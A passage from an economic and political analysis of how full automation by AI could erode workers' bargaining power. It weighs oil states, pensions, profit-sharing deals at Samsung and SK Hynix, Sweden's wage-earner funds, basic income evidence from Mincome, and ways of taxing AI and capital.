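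People whose work is needed therefore seem to gain political influence mainly when they can stop work together and their rulers can't force them back. Full automation would make a stoppage harmless, however well people organised. They would also have fewer shared workplaces to organise in, though living in cities and having phones would still help them organise.

These studies do not show that democracy must decline along with factory work. According to CIPE's *Is Deindustrialization a Threat to Democracy?*, manufacturing employment in the United States has fallen from a peak of about 27 per cent of the workforce to under 10 per cent, and the country still holds competitive elections. Drago and Laine cite a finding that 2024 was the 19th year in a row in which freedom declined worldwide, which is consistent with the worry, but that decline could have many other causes. In any case, no country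 has yet stopped needing labour in general, and most people who left factories went into offices, hospitals, shops and warehouses, where employers still needed them.

### What oil states can and cannot show

Oil states come closest to not needing their people's labour. In a rentier state, the government regularly receives a large income from outside the domestic economy, usually by selling oil or minerals. Pobedonostsev's *The pitfalls of rent-seeking* quotes a definition that also requires the government to be the main recipient. Such a government needs less tax from its people and can use this income to keep the army and the social elite loyal.

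Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. *The Resource State* (2017) reports a wide consensus that developing countries rich in natural resources tend to have weaker democracies and slower growth. But countries with bad governments may also fail to develop other industries, which leaves them dependent on oil. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with its own past over long periods, and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to promote dictatorship.

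Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the same data did show a harmful effect after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Once governments took control of the industry, they captured far more of that profit, and oil wealth then made transitions to democracy less likely. If they are right, the political effect of oil depends on who receives the income. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic avoided this effect. Together, these results suggest that oil money helps dictators stay in power more than it destroys established democracies.

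Even among dictatorships, oil has had very different effects on ordinary people. Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received slightly over $8,000 a person in natural resource income from 1995 to 2014. Oman expanded its public services quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, the rate fell from 263 to 109.

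Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers built welfare states when they faced a credible threat of revolt. Oman's ruler, for example, had fought a long war against rebels in the province of Dhofar. Omanis received generous welfare but not the power to remove their ruler, so welfare alone isn't proof of political influence. Drago and Laine doubt that revolt would work as well against a government with advanced surveillance and autonomous drones, and add that a ruler who gives way to a threat can return to repression later.

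Norway is the best-known case of a democracy that has shared its oil wealth widely. Oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue, and the country's public wealth fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden has pointed out that when the country found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, working courts and a critical press. This supports Masi and Ricciuti's finding and is encouraging for other long-established democracies.

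Norway has always needed its workers. About 70 per cent of government revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still run the hospitals, teach in the schools and serve in the army. A strike there would badly hurt both employers and the government. Norway's experience therefore shows that good institutions can survive a large oil windfall, but it doesn't show whether they would survive if the government no longer needed its people.

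AI also differs from oil in ways that could have opposite effects on political influence. Oil eventually runs low, which gives a government some reason to develop its people's skills, and producing it doesn't make teachers or soldiers unnecessary. But private companies would probably receive most of the income from AI, so the government would have to tax them. It might then come to depend on those companies and be less able to refuse when they asked for lower taxes.

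### The reply from pensions

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) think the argument may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour it values little, including the disabled, the destitute and above all the elderly. Pensioners can't strike, yet public pensions alone cost around 8 per cent of national income in the average OECD country. Trammell and Ho see no reason in principle why such payments couldn't continue indefinitely.

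They also suggest how the payments could last even if workers had no leverage. Today a rich person who evades tax faces a legal system that other rich people's taxes help to fund. Each pays because the others would enforce the rules against anyone who didn't. Voters and courts also support this arrangement, and most people in rich countries would think it wrong to let the old starve.

The wealthy may also have selfish reasons to keep democratic institutions. Ansell and Samuels (2018) argue that elites often design these institutions to suit themselves, and that democracy tends to favour the rich even when elites didn't design it. This is a reason to expect elections to continue, but it is less reassuring about transfers, because wealthy elites who tolerate democracy while it costs them little might stop if voters demanded a large part of their income.

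Full automation could turn the people who fund transfers from a majority into a small minority. Suppose a country has 100 adults, of whom 75 work and earn 100 each, and 25 are retired and receive 40 each. After full automation, five people own all the machines and the other 95 receive 40 each.

| | Today | Full automation, same total income | Full automation, income tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payers | 75 | 5 | 5 |
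| Recipients | 25 | 95 | 95 |
| Total income before transfers | 7,500 | 7,500 | 22,500 |
| Total payments | 1,000 | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| Payments as a share of income | 13% | 51% | 17% |
| Cost to each payer | 13 | 760 | 760 |

If automation makes the country much richer, the payments are affordable. If national income triples, they would take a share of it only slightly larger than pensions take today. Giving each recipient the 87 that a worker now keeps after paying for pensions would take about 37 per cent of the tripled income, which is within the range that some rich countries collect in tax.

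The recipients would also have 95 of the 100 votes, whereas pensioners today have only 25 and need support from people of working age. As long as elections decide policy, a universal payment should therefore be safer than pensions are now. Some indirect evidence comes from the United States, where in 1996 Congress ended the federal guarantee of cash aid to poor families with children, a minority with little political influence, but left retirement pensions alone.

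However, each owner would save 760 by ending the payments, far more than the 13 that a worker would save today by abolishing pensions. Five people can also reach an agreement much more easily than 75. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a shock, or a renegotiation among the wealthy, could upset the arrangement that makes each of them pay.

Pensioners also have allies whom the recipients in the example would lack. Workers pay for pensions partly because they expect to grow old and have parents who would otherwise need their help, whereas the five owners don't expect ever to need the payment. Workers can also strike on pensioners' behalf. In France in 1995, weeks of strikes by railway and other public-sector workers forced the government to drop a plan to cut their pension rights, though strikes in 2023 didn't stop a French government from raising the pension age. Pensions are therefore an imperfect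 example of payments to people without leverage, because the people who depend on them include millions of future recipients whose labour is still needed.

The comparison with pensions therefore works well for cost and votes, but less well for what would make a government obey the voters. Today an official who ignored an election result or a court ruling would need the help of other officials, police and soldiers, many of whom would have families living on the payments. If machines had taken over those jobs, 95 votes out of 100 might not be enough to make the government obey. A constitutional right to the payment would have the same problem, because somebody has to enforce it.

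A country could respond by keeping people in its courts, police and army after machines had replaced them elsewhere. They would cost more than machines and might perform worse, but a government would still need their consent to cancel an election or stop the payments. Competition with rival countries would make this policy hard to sustain, particularly in the army. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that rely on people for defence to fall behind those that don't. The pressure would be weaker on judges and local police because they don't have to fight a foreign army.

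## Profit sharing and employee ownership inside the firm

Employees who doubt that a future government would tax the owners of machines for their benefit can bargain with their own employer while it still needs their labour. They can ask for part of the profit in cash, for shares in the company, or for seats on its board.

| Design | Income | Influence | After dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash profit share | A set part of profit, on top of wages | None | Payments stop |
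| Employee shares | Dividends and any rise in the share price | Votes at shareholders' meetings | Employees keep the shares or the company buys them back, depending on the scheme |
| Board seats | None directly | A say in choosing and supervising managers | Former employees can no longer vote for representatives |

Share ownership and board seats often give employees less influence than they appear to. In a typical American employee stock ownership plan, a trust holds the shares and a trustee casts most of the votes. In Germany, a company's supervisory board appoints and oversees its managers. Employees elect a third of the board at companies with more than 500 staff and half at those with more than 2,000, but at the larger companies the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, can break a tie.

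Even majority ownership may not bring control. In 1994 most employees of United Airlines accepted lower pay in return for 55 per cent of the company, but they got only three of the twelve board seats. United still had a bitter dispute with its pilots in 2000, and the shares became worthless after it went bankrupt in 2002. People who own shares in their employer can lose their job and savings at the same time.

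### A tenth of the profit when half the staff leave

Suppose a firm has 100 workers, pays each 30,000 a year and shares 10 per cent of its profit equally among them. It then replaces half of them with machines that cost 500,000 a year in total. Payroll falls by 1.5 million, so after the cost of the machines, profit doubles from 1 million to 2 million.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 50 |
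| Payroll | 3,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Profit before the profit share | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Profit-share pool | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Payment to each remaining worker | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Payment to each dismissed worker | – | 0 |

Each remaining worker's profit-share payment rises fourfold, a gain of 3,000 a year, which gives them a reason not to strike on behalf of their dismissed colleagues. The workforce as a whole loses 1.5 million in wages and gains 100,000 in profit share. The firm would have to share 80 per cent of its profit to keep its employees' total income where it was, and all of the increase would still go to the half who kept their jobs.

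Profit sharing can protect jobs, but only if the profit share replaces part of the wage. Weitzman (1984) argued in *The Share Economy* that it makes firms keener to employ people, because a new worker adds a wage to the firm's costs but nothing to the profit share. Likewise, dismissing a worker saves the firm only the wage. If the firm paid a wage of 29,000 and a profit share of 1,000, instead of a wage of 30,000, a machine that replaced the worker would have to cost less than 29,000 to be worth installing. With a 10 per cent share, the effect is small.

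### SK Hynix and Samsung

The largest profit-sharing deals of the AI boom come from two South Korean memory-chip makers. In September 2025 SK Hynix agreed to give its employees 10 per cent of its operating profit every year for a decade, with no cap. *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* (Nam, 2026) reports that the company expects a profit of 250 trillion won in 2026. Employees would then share 25 trillion won, or about 700 million won (roughly $500,000) for each of 35,000 employees.

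Samsung Electronics capped its bonuses at half of base salary and had paid none in 2024, after its chip unit made operating losses. *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung's memory chip plants* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company's unions demanded 15 per cent of operating profit, an end to the cap and a 7 per cent pay rise. Management offered roughly 13 per cent, but for 2026 only. The unions called an 18-day strike to begin on 21 May, and about 48,000 members planned to join. The two sides reached a deal through government mediation the night before the strike was due to begin.

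| | SK Hynix | Samsung's chip division |
|---|---|---|
| Share of operating profit | 10% | 10.5% in shares, plus about 1.5% in cash |
| Runs until | 2034 | 2035 |
| Condition | None reported | Chip profit above 200 trillion won a year to 2028, then above 100 trillion |
| Employees covered | 33,000–35,000 | About 78,000 |
| Average bonus for 2026 | About 700 million won | 509 million won ($338,000) |

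The average for Samsung comes from a company official quoted in B360 (2026). *Samsung workers approve pay deal, shares surge* (Jin and Kim, 2026) reports that employees can sell a third of their shares immediately, a third after a year and the rest after two years. Of the 62,616 workers who voted, 74 per cent approved the deal.

For 2026 alone, the union seems to have gained little over what it had turned down. The average bonus multiplied by 78,000 employees comes to about 40 trillion won, roughly the total the mediators had proposed before the talks collapsed. Management's one-off offer of 13 per cent was slightly higher than the final 12 per cent. The union's main gain was that the formula would last ten years.

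Samsung's special bonus for chip workers may pay out in only a few of the years it covers. If the chip division earns just over 200 trillion won in 2028, its workers will share about 21 trillion won in special bonuses, but if it earns just under that, they will get none. Even the later threshold of 100 trillion won is far above anything Samsung earned before the AI boom. Its highest annual profit before 2026, from all its businesses together, was 58.9 trillion won.

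The deal also divided the workforce. Chip workers share 40 per cent of the special bonus pool across the division, and the other 60 per cent goes to business units based on their results, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics to Pay Semiconductor Special Bonuses for 10 Years* (2026). A memory worker with a salary of 80 million won can expect a bonus of about 626 million won, while employees who make phones, televisions and appliances get shares worth 6 million won.

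The union that negotiated the deal lost so many members that it no longer represented a majority of the staff, according to Fan (2026), in *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*. In June, a court rejected a smaller union's attempt to suspend the agreement. In August, a union for the consumer divisions demanded extra pay worth 1,000 Samsung shares per employee (Lee, 2026, *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks*). The National Samsung Electronics Union, which led the 2024 strike, has since voted to reject the special bonus and prepare legal action. All its delegates from the chip division resigned in protest, iNews24 reports.

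SK Hynix renegotiated its ten-year bonus agreement after one year, at a time of record profits. It had promised to pay the bonuses in cash, but in August 2026 its negotiators agreed with union representatives to pay 60 per cent in shares. The production workers rejected this, then voted 57 per cent in favour of an even split between cash and shares (Nam (2026), in *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*). The new agreement also lets the company defer up to 3 per cent of wages when it makes a loss. Some shareholders are suing the chief executive, arguing that bonuses linked to operating profit need shareholders' approval.

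### Why the chip workers had leverage

Samsung and SK Hynix make about two-thirds of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory. They and the American company Micron are the only makers of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. Memory was so scarce in 2026 that Apple reportedly agreed immediately when Samsung doubled its price. Customers had no other source for the missing chips, so lost production would have been unusually expensive.

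Automation did not remove this leverage at Samsung's plants. In a one-day walkout in April, output on the affected shift reportedly fell by 58 per cent at the foundry, which makes chips designed by other companies, but by only 18 per cent in memory production. The memory lines could evidently run for a while with few people. A long strike would have been riskier, because chips take months to make and a stoppage partway through can ruin silicon wafers worth $20,000 each.

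The unions couldn't fully use this threat. A court ordered them to prevent damage to materials during a strike, and each of the two main unions could be fined 100 million won a day if it failed to comply. Reuters' *Samsung Electronics, union hold last-ditch talks to avert strike* (2026) reports that the government was also considering emergency arbitration, which would have banned the strike for 30 days. Samsung provides nearly a quarter of South Korea's exports, so the government had reason to press both sides to settle.

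Estimates of the strike's cost varied widely. Tom's Hardware gives JPMorgan's figure of just over 4 trillion won in lost revenue and an academic's estimate of 1 trillion won a day, or 18 trillion in all. Some industry estimates went as high as 100 trillion. Paying 40 trillion won in bonuses just to avoid one strike would have been worthwhile only if the highest estimates were right.

Samsung probably also paid to keep its staff. The union's chairman said that about 200 employees had left for SK Hynix in four months. Workers can bargain harder when a rival offers better-paid jobs, and the threat to leave was credible because people were already leaving. The boom had also greatly increased the surplus they could bargain over. Workers could lose both advantages if the memory shortage ends.

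Workers who make scarce chips still need to be organised to win a share of the profits. Micron made almost $85 billion in its 2026 financial year, and about a dozen of its workers in Taiwan held a one-day strike in October, the first in the country's chip industry. *You Know These AI Chips That Are Making Billions of Dollars?* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a deal with one union was criticised for containing no profit sharing. Members of another union, which represents about 2,300 workers, voted overwhelmingly to reject the deal.

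Other Korean unions, including those at Hyundai, the telecom operator LG Uplus and the messaging company Kakao, soon demanded similar formulas. An economist at Barclays objected that workers whom the law already protects from dismissal would get a "free option", because they would share in the good years without losing much in the bad ones (The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026)). The objection is fair for workers who are hard to dismiss, but it would be weaker if machines made their jobs less secure. In September the labour ministry issued guidelines that exempt employers from bargaining over bonuses set as a fixed percentage of profit (The Korea Times' *Labor ministry's new guidelines exclude profit-linked bonus demands from mandatory bargaining* (2026)). This will probably make it harder to strike lawfully for a formula like Samsung's.

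### The United Auto Workers' demand

United Auto Workers (UAW) president Shawn Fain warned the union's convention in June 2026 that AI and robots threatened manufacturing jobs. According to Carscoops' *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs*, the union wants workers to share in the gains from automation and guarantees that automation won't simply mean fewer jobs. Carscoops reports no percentage or sum for the workers' share, so the demand is so far only a bargaining position.

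American car workers already have profit sharing, but with a different formula from the Korean ones. General Motors pays each full-time UAW member about $1,000 for every billion dollars of profit it makes in North America, which came to as much as $14,500 for 2024. If the company halved its staff and doubled its profit, each remaining worker's payment would double but the total payout would stay the same, so the workers' share of profit would fall by half. To get a constant share of the gains from automation, the union would need a pool like Samsung's, and it would still need another way to help those who lost their jobs.

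Workers could take their share of the gains from automation as shorter hours. In its 2023 negotiations with the Detroit carmakers, the UAW asked for a 32-hour week at 40 hours' pay but didn't get it. Shorter hours at full pay would spread the gains among more people than a bonus for the workers who remain, as long as the employer still needed the work.

### Evidence from France and Germany

France has required larger companies to share profits since 1967. The legal formula, leaving out tax, is:

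profit share = ½ × (profit − 5% of equity) × (wages ÷ value added)

Equity is the owners' capital in the company, so employees share only what it earns beyond a basic return of 5 per cent. Value added is roughly what the company produces minus what it buys from other firms.

France's mandatory profit-sharing law originally covered companies with more than 100 employees, and in 1990 the government lowered the threshold to 50. *The Effects of Mandatory Profit-Sharing on Workers and Firms* (Nimier-David, Sraer and Thesmar, 2023) compares newly covered companies with similar ones whose obligations stayed the same. Profit sharing raised the labour share in the newly covered companies by 1.8 percentage points and lowered the profit share by 1.4 points. It had no detectable effect on investment or productivity. Total pay rose for low-skilled workers and stayed about the same for high-skilled ones,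 whose other pay seems to have grown more slowly to compensate.

This is good evidence that profit sharing can raise workers' total pay rather than just replace wages, at least for low-skilled workers. Before the reform, an unusual number of firms stayed just below 100 employees, which shows that owners regarded profit sharing as a cost. The effect is modest, though. The American labour share has fallen by more than 13 percentage points since 1960, about seven times as much as the French scheme added.

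The French formula also becomes less generous as a firm automates, because it includes wages as a share of value added. Suppose the firm in the example has equity of 5 million and its machine costs all count as depreciation, which is part of value added. Wages fall from 75 to 37.5 per cent of value added. Profit doubles, but the pool rises only from about 281,000 to 328,000, so it falls from 28 to 16 per cent of profit.

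Board seats for workers appear to do less for pay. In August 1994, Germany stopped requiring employee representatives on the boards of new stock corporations with fewer than 500 staff, but existing companies had to keep them. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Jäger, Schoefer and Heining compared companies founded just before and just after that date. Giving workers a third of the seats had no detectable effect on wages or the labour share. It didn't discourage investment, and may have increased it.

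This result concerns employee representatives who are a minority on the board and can be outvoted by shareholders' representatives, so it is weak evidence of what equal representation would do. The finding on investment suggests that employee representatives didn't generally stop companies from buying machines. They may still have affected how companies introduced the machines, by getting earlier warning or more retraining, which wouldn't show up in wages.

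### Employee-owned firms

*Employee ownership and firm performance* (O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé, 2016) combined 102 samples covering 56,984 firms. Firms with employee ownership performed slightly better. The average correlation between ownership and performance was 0.04, so ownership accounts for less than 0.2 per cent of the variation in performance between firms, and some of that may be because successful firms are more willing to give employees shares. The review is stronger evidence that employee ownership does no harm than that it makes firms more productive.

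Job security may matter more to employees. Kurtulus and Kruse (2017), in *How Did Employee Ownership Firms Weather the Last Two Recessions?*, found that American public companies with employee ownership cut fewer jobs in downturns. But a company may keep staff through a recession because it expects to need them again, and it has no such reason to keep people whom machines can permanently replace.

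### Moving profits and excluding workers

A company can reduce a profit share by moving profit elsewhere. Suppose the automated firm in the example belongs to a group that also owns the robot maker. If the robot maker raises its annual charge by 1.5 million, the factory's profit falls from 2 million to 500,000 and the pool from 200,000 to 50,000, while the group's total profit stays the same. Calculating the share from the whole group's profit would prevent this, though a company could still pay the money to a separate owner of the robots or data centres.

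The definition of profit can matter as much as the percentage shared. The writer Art Buchwald had a contract for a share of the net profits of *Coming to America*, one of the biggest hits of 1988. Paramount calculated that the film had made no net profit. A California court later found parts of the studio's formula unconscionable, but few employees could afford to fight such a case. Operating profit, which the Korean deals use, is harder to manipulate because public companies have to report it.

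Subcontracted workers usually get no share of the profits, even when they work on the same site. SK Hynix's subcontractors protested outside its factory in Cheongju in the spring of 2026, and a new Korean law gives such workers more scope to bargain directly with the company at the top of the subcontracting chain (The Korea Times, 2026). In the law's first 100 days, many of them asked to bargain but few began negotiations (Hwang, 2026, *S. Korea*). A generous profit share gives employees a reason to keep subcontracted workers out of the scheme, because each new member reduces everyone else's payment.

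Profit sharing inside the firm excludes most people displaced by AI, because they will not have worked for the companies that profit from it. A translator who loses work to an AI system has no claim on the profits of the system's developer or of the company that made its memory chips.

### Rights that outlast the job

A scheme could let people keep their share after dismissal. If all 100 original workers in the example kept equal rights to the pool, each would receive 2,000 a year, instead of half receiving 4,000 and the rest nothing. The remaining workers would then no longer gain a larger share from the dismissals. But 2,000 a year would replace only a small part of a dismissed worker's 30,000 wage.

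If the firm gave its staff new shares equal to 1 per cent of the company every year, their stake would grow to about 18 per cent after 20 years. If the firm then paid out all of its 2 million profit as dividends, they would receive about 360,000, or 3,600 for each of the original workers. But workers may not be able to keep their shares. Many American plans at private companies buy people out when they leave, so a worker dismissed early in an automation programme could receive a price that doesn't yet reflect the profits the programme will bring.

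Samsung's chip workers can keep their shares, so they are in a much better position. Even so, at a dividend yield of 2 per cent, shares worth 626 million won would pay about 12.5 million a year, so it would take more than six such bonuses to replace an 80 million won salary with dividends. Workers could also sell the shares as the restrictions end and buy a broader mix of investments, which would protect them if Samsung did badly.

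Lasting rights of this kind help people who had a good job at a profitable firm before automation, but not those who were too young to have been hired by then.

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Rudolf Meidner, an economist at LO, Sweden's confederation of blue-collar unions, made the most ambitious attempt to separate ownership from individual jobs. LO sought equal pay for equal work across all firms, so workers at very profitable companies asked for less than those companies could afford. Meidner wanted workers to share collectively in the resulting extra profits.

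Under the plan that LO adopted in 1976, larger companies would issue new shares worth 20 per cent of their profit each year to funds run by the unions. The money would stay in the company, but the funds' stake would grow every year. If annual profit equalled 10 per cent of a company's value, the new shares would be worth 2 per cent of that value, and the funds would own half the company after about 35 years. If profit equalled 20 per cent, it would take about 18 years.

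This design would have solved some of the problems of profit sharing. The funds' income would have depended on profit rather than employment, so a heavily automated company would have gone on issuing shares. Because the funds covered many companies, the workers of one firm couldn't have kept all the gains, and the unions would eventually have had the votes to decide how companies used machines. But the plan gave individuals no shares of their own and relied on unions to represent everyone. It isn't clear whom those unions would have answered to if automation had reduced employment.

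Business owners saw that the plan would eventually transfer control of their companies, and campaigned hard against it. The Social Democrats, LO's political allies, lost power in 1976 after 44 years in government, although a dispute over nuclear power also hurt them. Polls found limited support for the plan even among union members, who would have received no payments. The party returned to office in 1982 and passed a much weaker version the next year, after about 75,000 people had marched against the funds in Stockholm. Its leaders had never been enthusiastic, and during the parliamentary debate a photographer caught the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, writing a rude verse about the funds.

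The law created five regional funds, financed by a tax on high profits and a small payroll charge. They had to buy existing shares on the market, and each could hold at most 8 per cent of the votes in a listed company, so the five together could never have a majority. Contributions were to end in 1990. By then the funds owned only a few per cent of the Swedish stock market.

A centre-right government abolished Sweden's wage-earner funds after winning the 1991 election, with little resistance, and put much of the money into research foundations. Under the original plan, the funds would have taken 35 years to acquire a majority stake in a typical company. Sweden held elections every three years at the time, so opponents would have had about a dozen chances to stop the process before it was complete. Voters also had no regular payment from the funds to defend.

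## Taxing AI and capital to pay everyone an income

A universal basic income would reach people whom profit sharing leaves out. The government would pay everyone the same regular sum, without conditions, and fund it by taxing the income from machines or through other taxes.

Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing the gains from AI by how much control over capital they give ordinary people, and basic income comes near the bottom. The only option that gives people less control is relying on the owners' generosity, which they know of nobody proposing. People who receive a basic income can vote for the politicians who tax and regulate companies, but they have no direct say over the companies or their machines. Public wealth funds give people somewhat more control, and individual shareholdings give them more still. At the top of the ranking, citizens could switch off the machines themselves.

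People could use a basic income to buy shares, so in principle cash lets each person decide how much control to have. Trammell and Ho say a government might still prefer to hand out capital, partly because many people might save too little or invest badly. They add that concentrated ownership could endanger everyone, a risk that individual savers have little reason to consider.

### How a basic income could affect wages

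*Debating Basic Income* (2017) argues that a basic income would let people leave exploitative jobs. In the Marxist view it draws on, workers can choose between employers but can't refuse all of them unless they have enough money to live on without a job.

A basic income raises the worker's fallback but doesn't raise the wage in the wage formula, because, unlike unemployment benefit, it continues when the worker takes a job. If the government pays the worker in the earlier example 20 a day whether or not they work, the fallback rises from 20 to 40, but the value of a deal also rises by 20, so the surplus is still 80 and the wage is still 60. Any effect on wages has to come from things the formula leaves out, such as how long people can afford to go without pay and how many of them choose to work.

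Wright argued in *Basic Income, Stakeholder Grants, and Class Analysis* that a generous basic income would give workers a guaranteed strike fund. It would help the workers without strike pay in the earlier example hold out for 41 days, but it wouldn't change that limit, because they would receive the income whether or not they were on strike. Wright thought a basic income would do more for workers than a single large grant, which many people would lose through bad luck or waste.

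The fund would be useful only if the government kept paying strikers. Under American law since 1981, a household that didn't qualify for food stamps before a member went on strike generally can't qualify during the strike. A future government could try to add a similar condition to a basic income.

The Economic Security Project's *Guaranteed Income and Worker Power* (2021) suggests that roughly $850 billion in pandemic cash payments may have contributed to that year's wave of American strikes. The timing fits, but employers were also short of workers, which would have made striking easier even without the payments.

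*Exit strategy or exit trap* (2022) questions whether being able to quit would help people in insecure jobs. A cleaner who quits is easy to replace and may struggle to find another job. A basic income therefore seems likely to do more for workers who can act together, or whose skills are scarce, than for those with the least power.

### The Mincome experiment

The best evidence on wages comes from Dauphin, a small town in Manitoba, Canada. In the 1970s, an experiment called Mincome offered everyone in the town a guaranteed income for three years. A family of four with no earnings could receive $19,500 a year in 2014 dollars, about half the median household income.

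*When Poverty Disappears* (Calnitsky, 2016) analysed a survey that the original researchers had sent to businesses in Dauphin and seven other towns but never used. They sent it before the payments began and again about nine months into the programme. By the second survey, firms in Dauphin were offering much higher wages, while wages in the other towns had hardly changed. This contradicts the theory that employers would cut pay because the government was topping it up.

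Labour market participation in Dauphin fell by 11.3 percentage points, and Calnitsky attributes nearly 30 per cent of that fall to living in a community where everyone could get the payments. Scarcer labour could therefore explain some of the rise in wages.

Only about a fifth of the surveys came back. Response rates were similar in Dauphin and the other towns, and similar before and during the experiment, so selective replies are less likely to have produced the result. A bigger weakness is that Dauphin was the only town where everyone was eligible, so another change in its economy could have raised wages there.

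Employers' behaviour gives the finding some support. Calnitsky found that North American business groups had been open to guaranteed incomes that were small or had work requirements, but had firmly opposed generous, unconditional ones. According to a summary by BIEN, a basic income network, Calnitsky later warned that a payment could also help employers exploit people if it replaced other parts of the welfare state and left them less secure.

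Mincome may overstate how much a basic income funded from AI would raise wages because, unlike a basic income, it reduced a family's payment by 50 cents for each dollar the family earned. Suppose the worker in the example keeps only half of each extra unit of pay, and the fallback of 20 is something the programme doesn't count, such as the value of free time. Nash's rule then gives a wage of 70 instead of 60, because the firm has to offer more to make working worthwhile. A basic income funded by a 50 per cent tax on wages would have the same effect, but one funded by taxing machines would not.

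Corinth and Mayhew (2026) report that guaranteed-income pilots in the United States reduced employment by 3.2 percentage points. They advise caution because most pilots were small and lost many participants, and even the best ran during or soon after the pandemic. Pilots that pay a few people scattered across a city also can't show much about wages, because they don't make labour noticeably scarcer.

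These effects on wages would not last under full automation. A basic income could support strikers comfortably for years, but employers would not need to make them an offer because machines would do the work.

### Which taxes would keep raising money

Growiec and colleagues use their model of how income is divided among machines, people and AI software to compare several ways to fund a basic income. They claim that an equal payment on its own leaves inequality unchanged, which is true of absolute differences but not of relative ones. If one person has an income of 20 and another has 180, giving each of them 100 leaves the gap at 160 but reduces the richer person's share of their combined income from 90 to 70 per cent. They accept in a footnote that the Gini coefficient would change slightly, but in this example it would halve, from 0.4 to 0.2.

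The effect of paying everyone an equal income depends on how the government funds it. Suppose one person has an income of 20 and another has 180. If the government collected 100 from each person and paid each of them 100, their incomes would not change. A 20 per cent tax on both incomes would raise 40, and sharing that equally would leave them with 36 and 164.

One proposed source of funding is a tax on tokens, the small units of text that an AI model reads and writes. Growiec and colleagues treat a token tax as a tax on the income of AI software, and a tax on compute or robots as a tax on physical capital. In the short run, a token tax could reduce inequality more than a tax on physical capital, because ownership of AI software is especially concentrated. But they expect software's share of income to shrink towards zero in the long run, and the revenue from taxing it would shrink too.

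Continuing the earlier numerical example, a 20 per cent tax on each kind of income would raise these shares of output, if the taxes didn't affect investment:

| | Physical capital | Total thinking | Capital tax | Token tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI adds thinking | 1 | 9 | 18% | 2% |
| Physical capital catches up | 9 | 9 | 10% | 9% |
| AI thinking pulls ahead again | 9 | 81 | 18% | 2% |

The token tax fades only if AI thinking keeps growing faster than the hardware, which is uncertain. That result also applies to what the software itself earns, and a tax on token sales would raise much more. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045, a 20 per cent tax on the AI companies' profits would raise $80 billion, while the same rate on their $40 trillion of sales would raise up to $8 trillion. Customers would buy less under a sales tax, however, and they or the owners of compute would bear much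 of the cost.

Capital taxes have a more lasting base, but governments may struggle to collect them. Companies can build their next data centre abroad, and they can often move profits without moving machines. The European Commission calculated that one of Apple's Irish subsidiaries paid 0.005 per cent tax on its European profits in 2014. Growiec and colleagues expect tax havens to flourish without international cooperation, which is hard to maintain. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent, but in 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from its main rules.

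Taxes on land and energy would be easier to enforce because land can't move abroad and electricity meters already record how much power a data centre uses. A tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of it either. But income from natural resources is less than 5 per cent of the total, so even taking all of it would raise far less than the 17 per cent needed for the payments in the earlier example after output tripled. The value of land is also hard to separate from the value of what people have built on it. These taxes would become more useful if sites and power became the main limits on production.

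A growing tax base helps people only if the payment grows too. If average income rises by 10 per cent a year, a fixed payment that starts at 20 per cent of average income will be worth less than 8 per cent of it after ten years. Growiec and colleagues favour linking the payment to capital income, but they expect the owners of capital to lobby for slower increases.

Inflation can shrink a fixed payment, as it did in Iran. In 2010 the Iranian government began paying nearly everyone 455,000 rials a month to make up for cuts in fuel and food subsidies. It left the amount unchanged for years, and by 2018 prices had more than tripled. A later government can therefore take away most of a basic income without voting to abolish it, by leaving the amount fixed while prices rise.

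### Taxing spending first and capital later

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes while automation spreads, and taxing capital heavily only at a later stage. Taxes on wages would raise less and less. In their model, the most a government can collect from wages, as a share of output, is:

maximum revenue = s / (1 + εs)

Here s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent of output when the labour share is 60 per cent and 18 per cent when it is 20 per cent.

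Korinek and Lockwood would avoid taxing the normal return on capital, which is the return investors need in order to invest. Someone who invests 100 at 5 per cent a year has 432 after 30 years. If a tax takes 40 per cent of the return each year, they have 243, so they have less reason to save and the economy builds fewer machines. A constant tax on spending doesn't favour spending now over spending later. It also taxes existing wealth when people spend it.

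Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5 per cent to replace all existing American taxes, even before paying for a basic income. Such a high rate would encourage people to evade the tax or to do more for themselves at home. But the tax would be harder to avoid by moving a data centre, because it depends on where the customer is.

Poorer people spend a larger share of their income than richer people do, so a consumption tax alone would take a larger share of their income. Dividing the revenue equally among everyone can more than make up for this. If one person spends 20, another spends 100 and the tax is 25 per cent, they pay 5 and 25. Each then receives 15, so the poorer person gains 10. But Growiec and colleagues find that a consumption tax reduces inequality less than a capital tax, because people who live on wages also pay the consumption tax.

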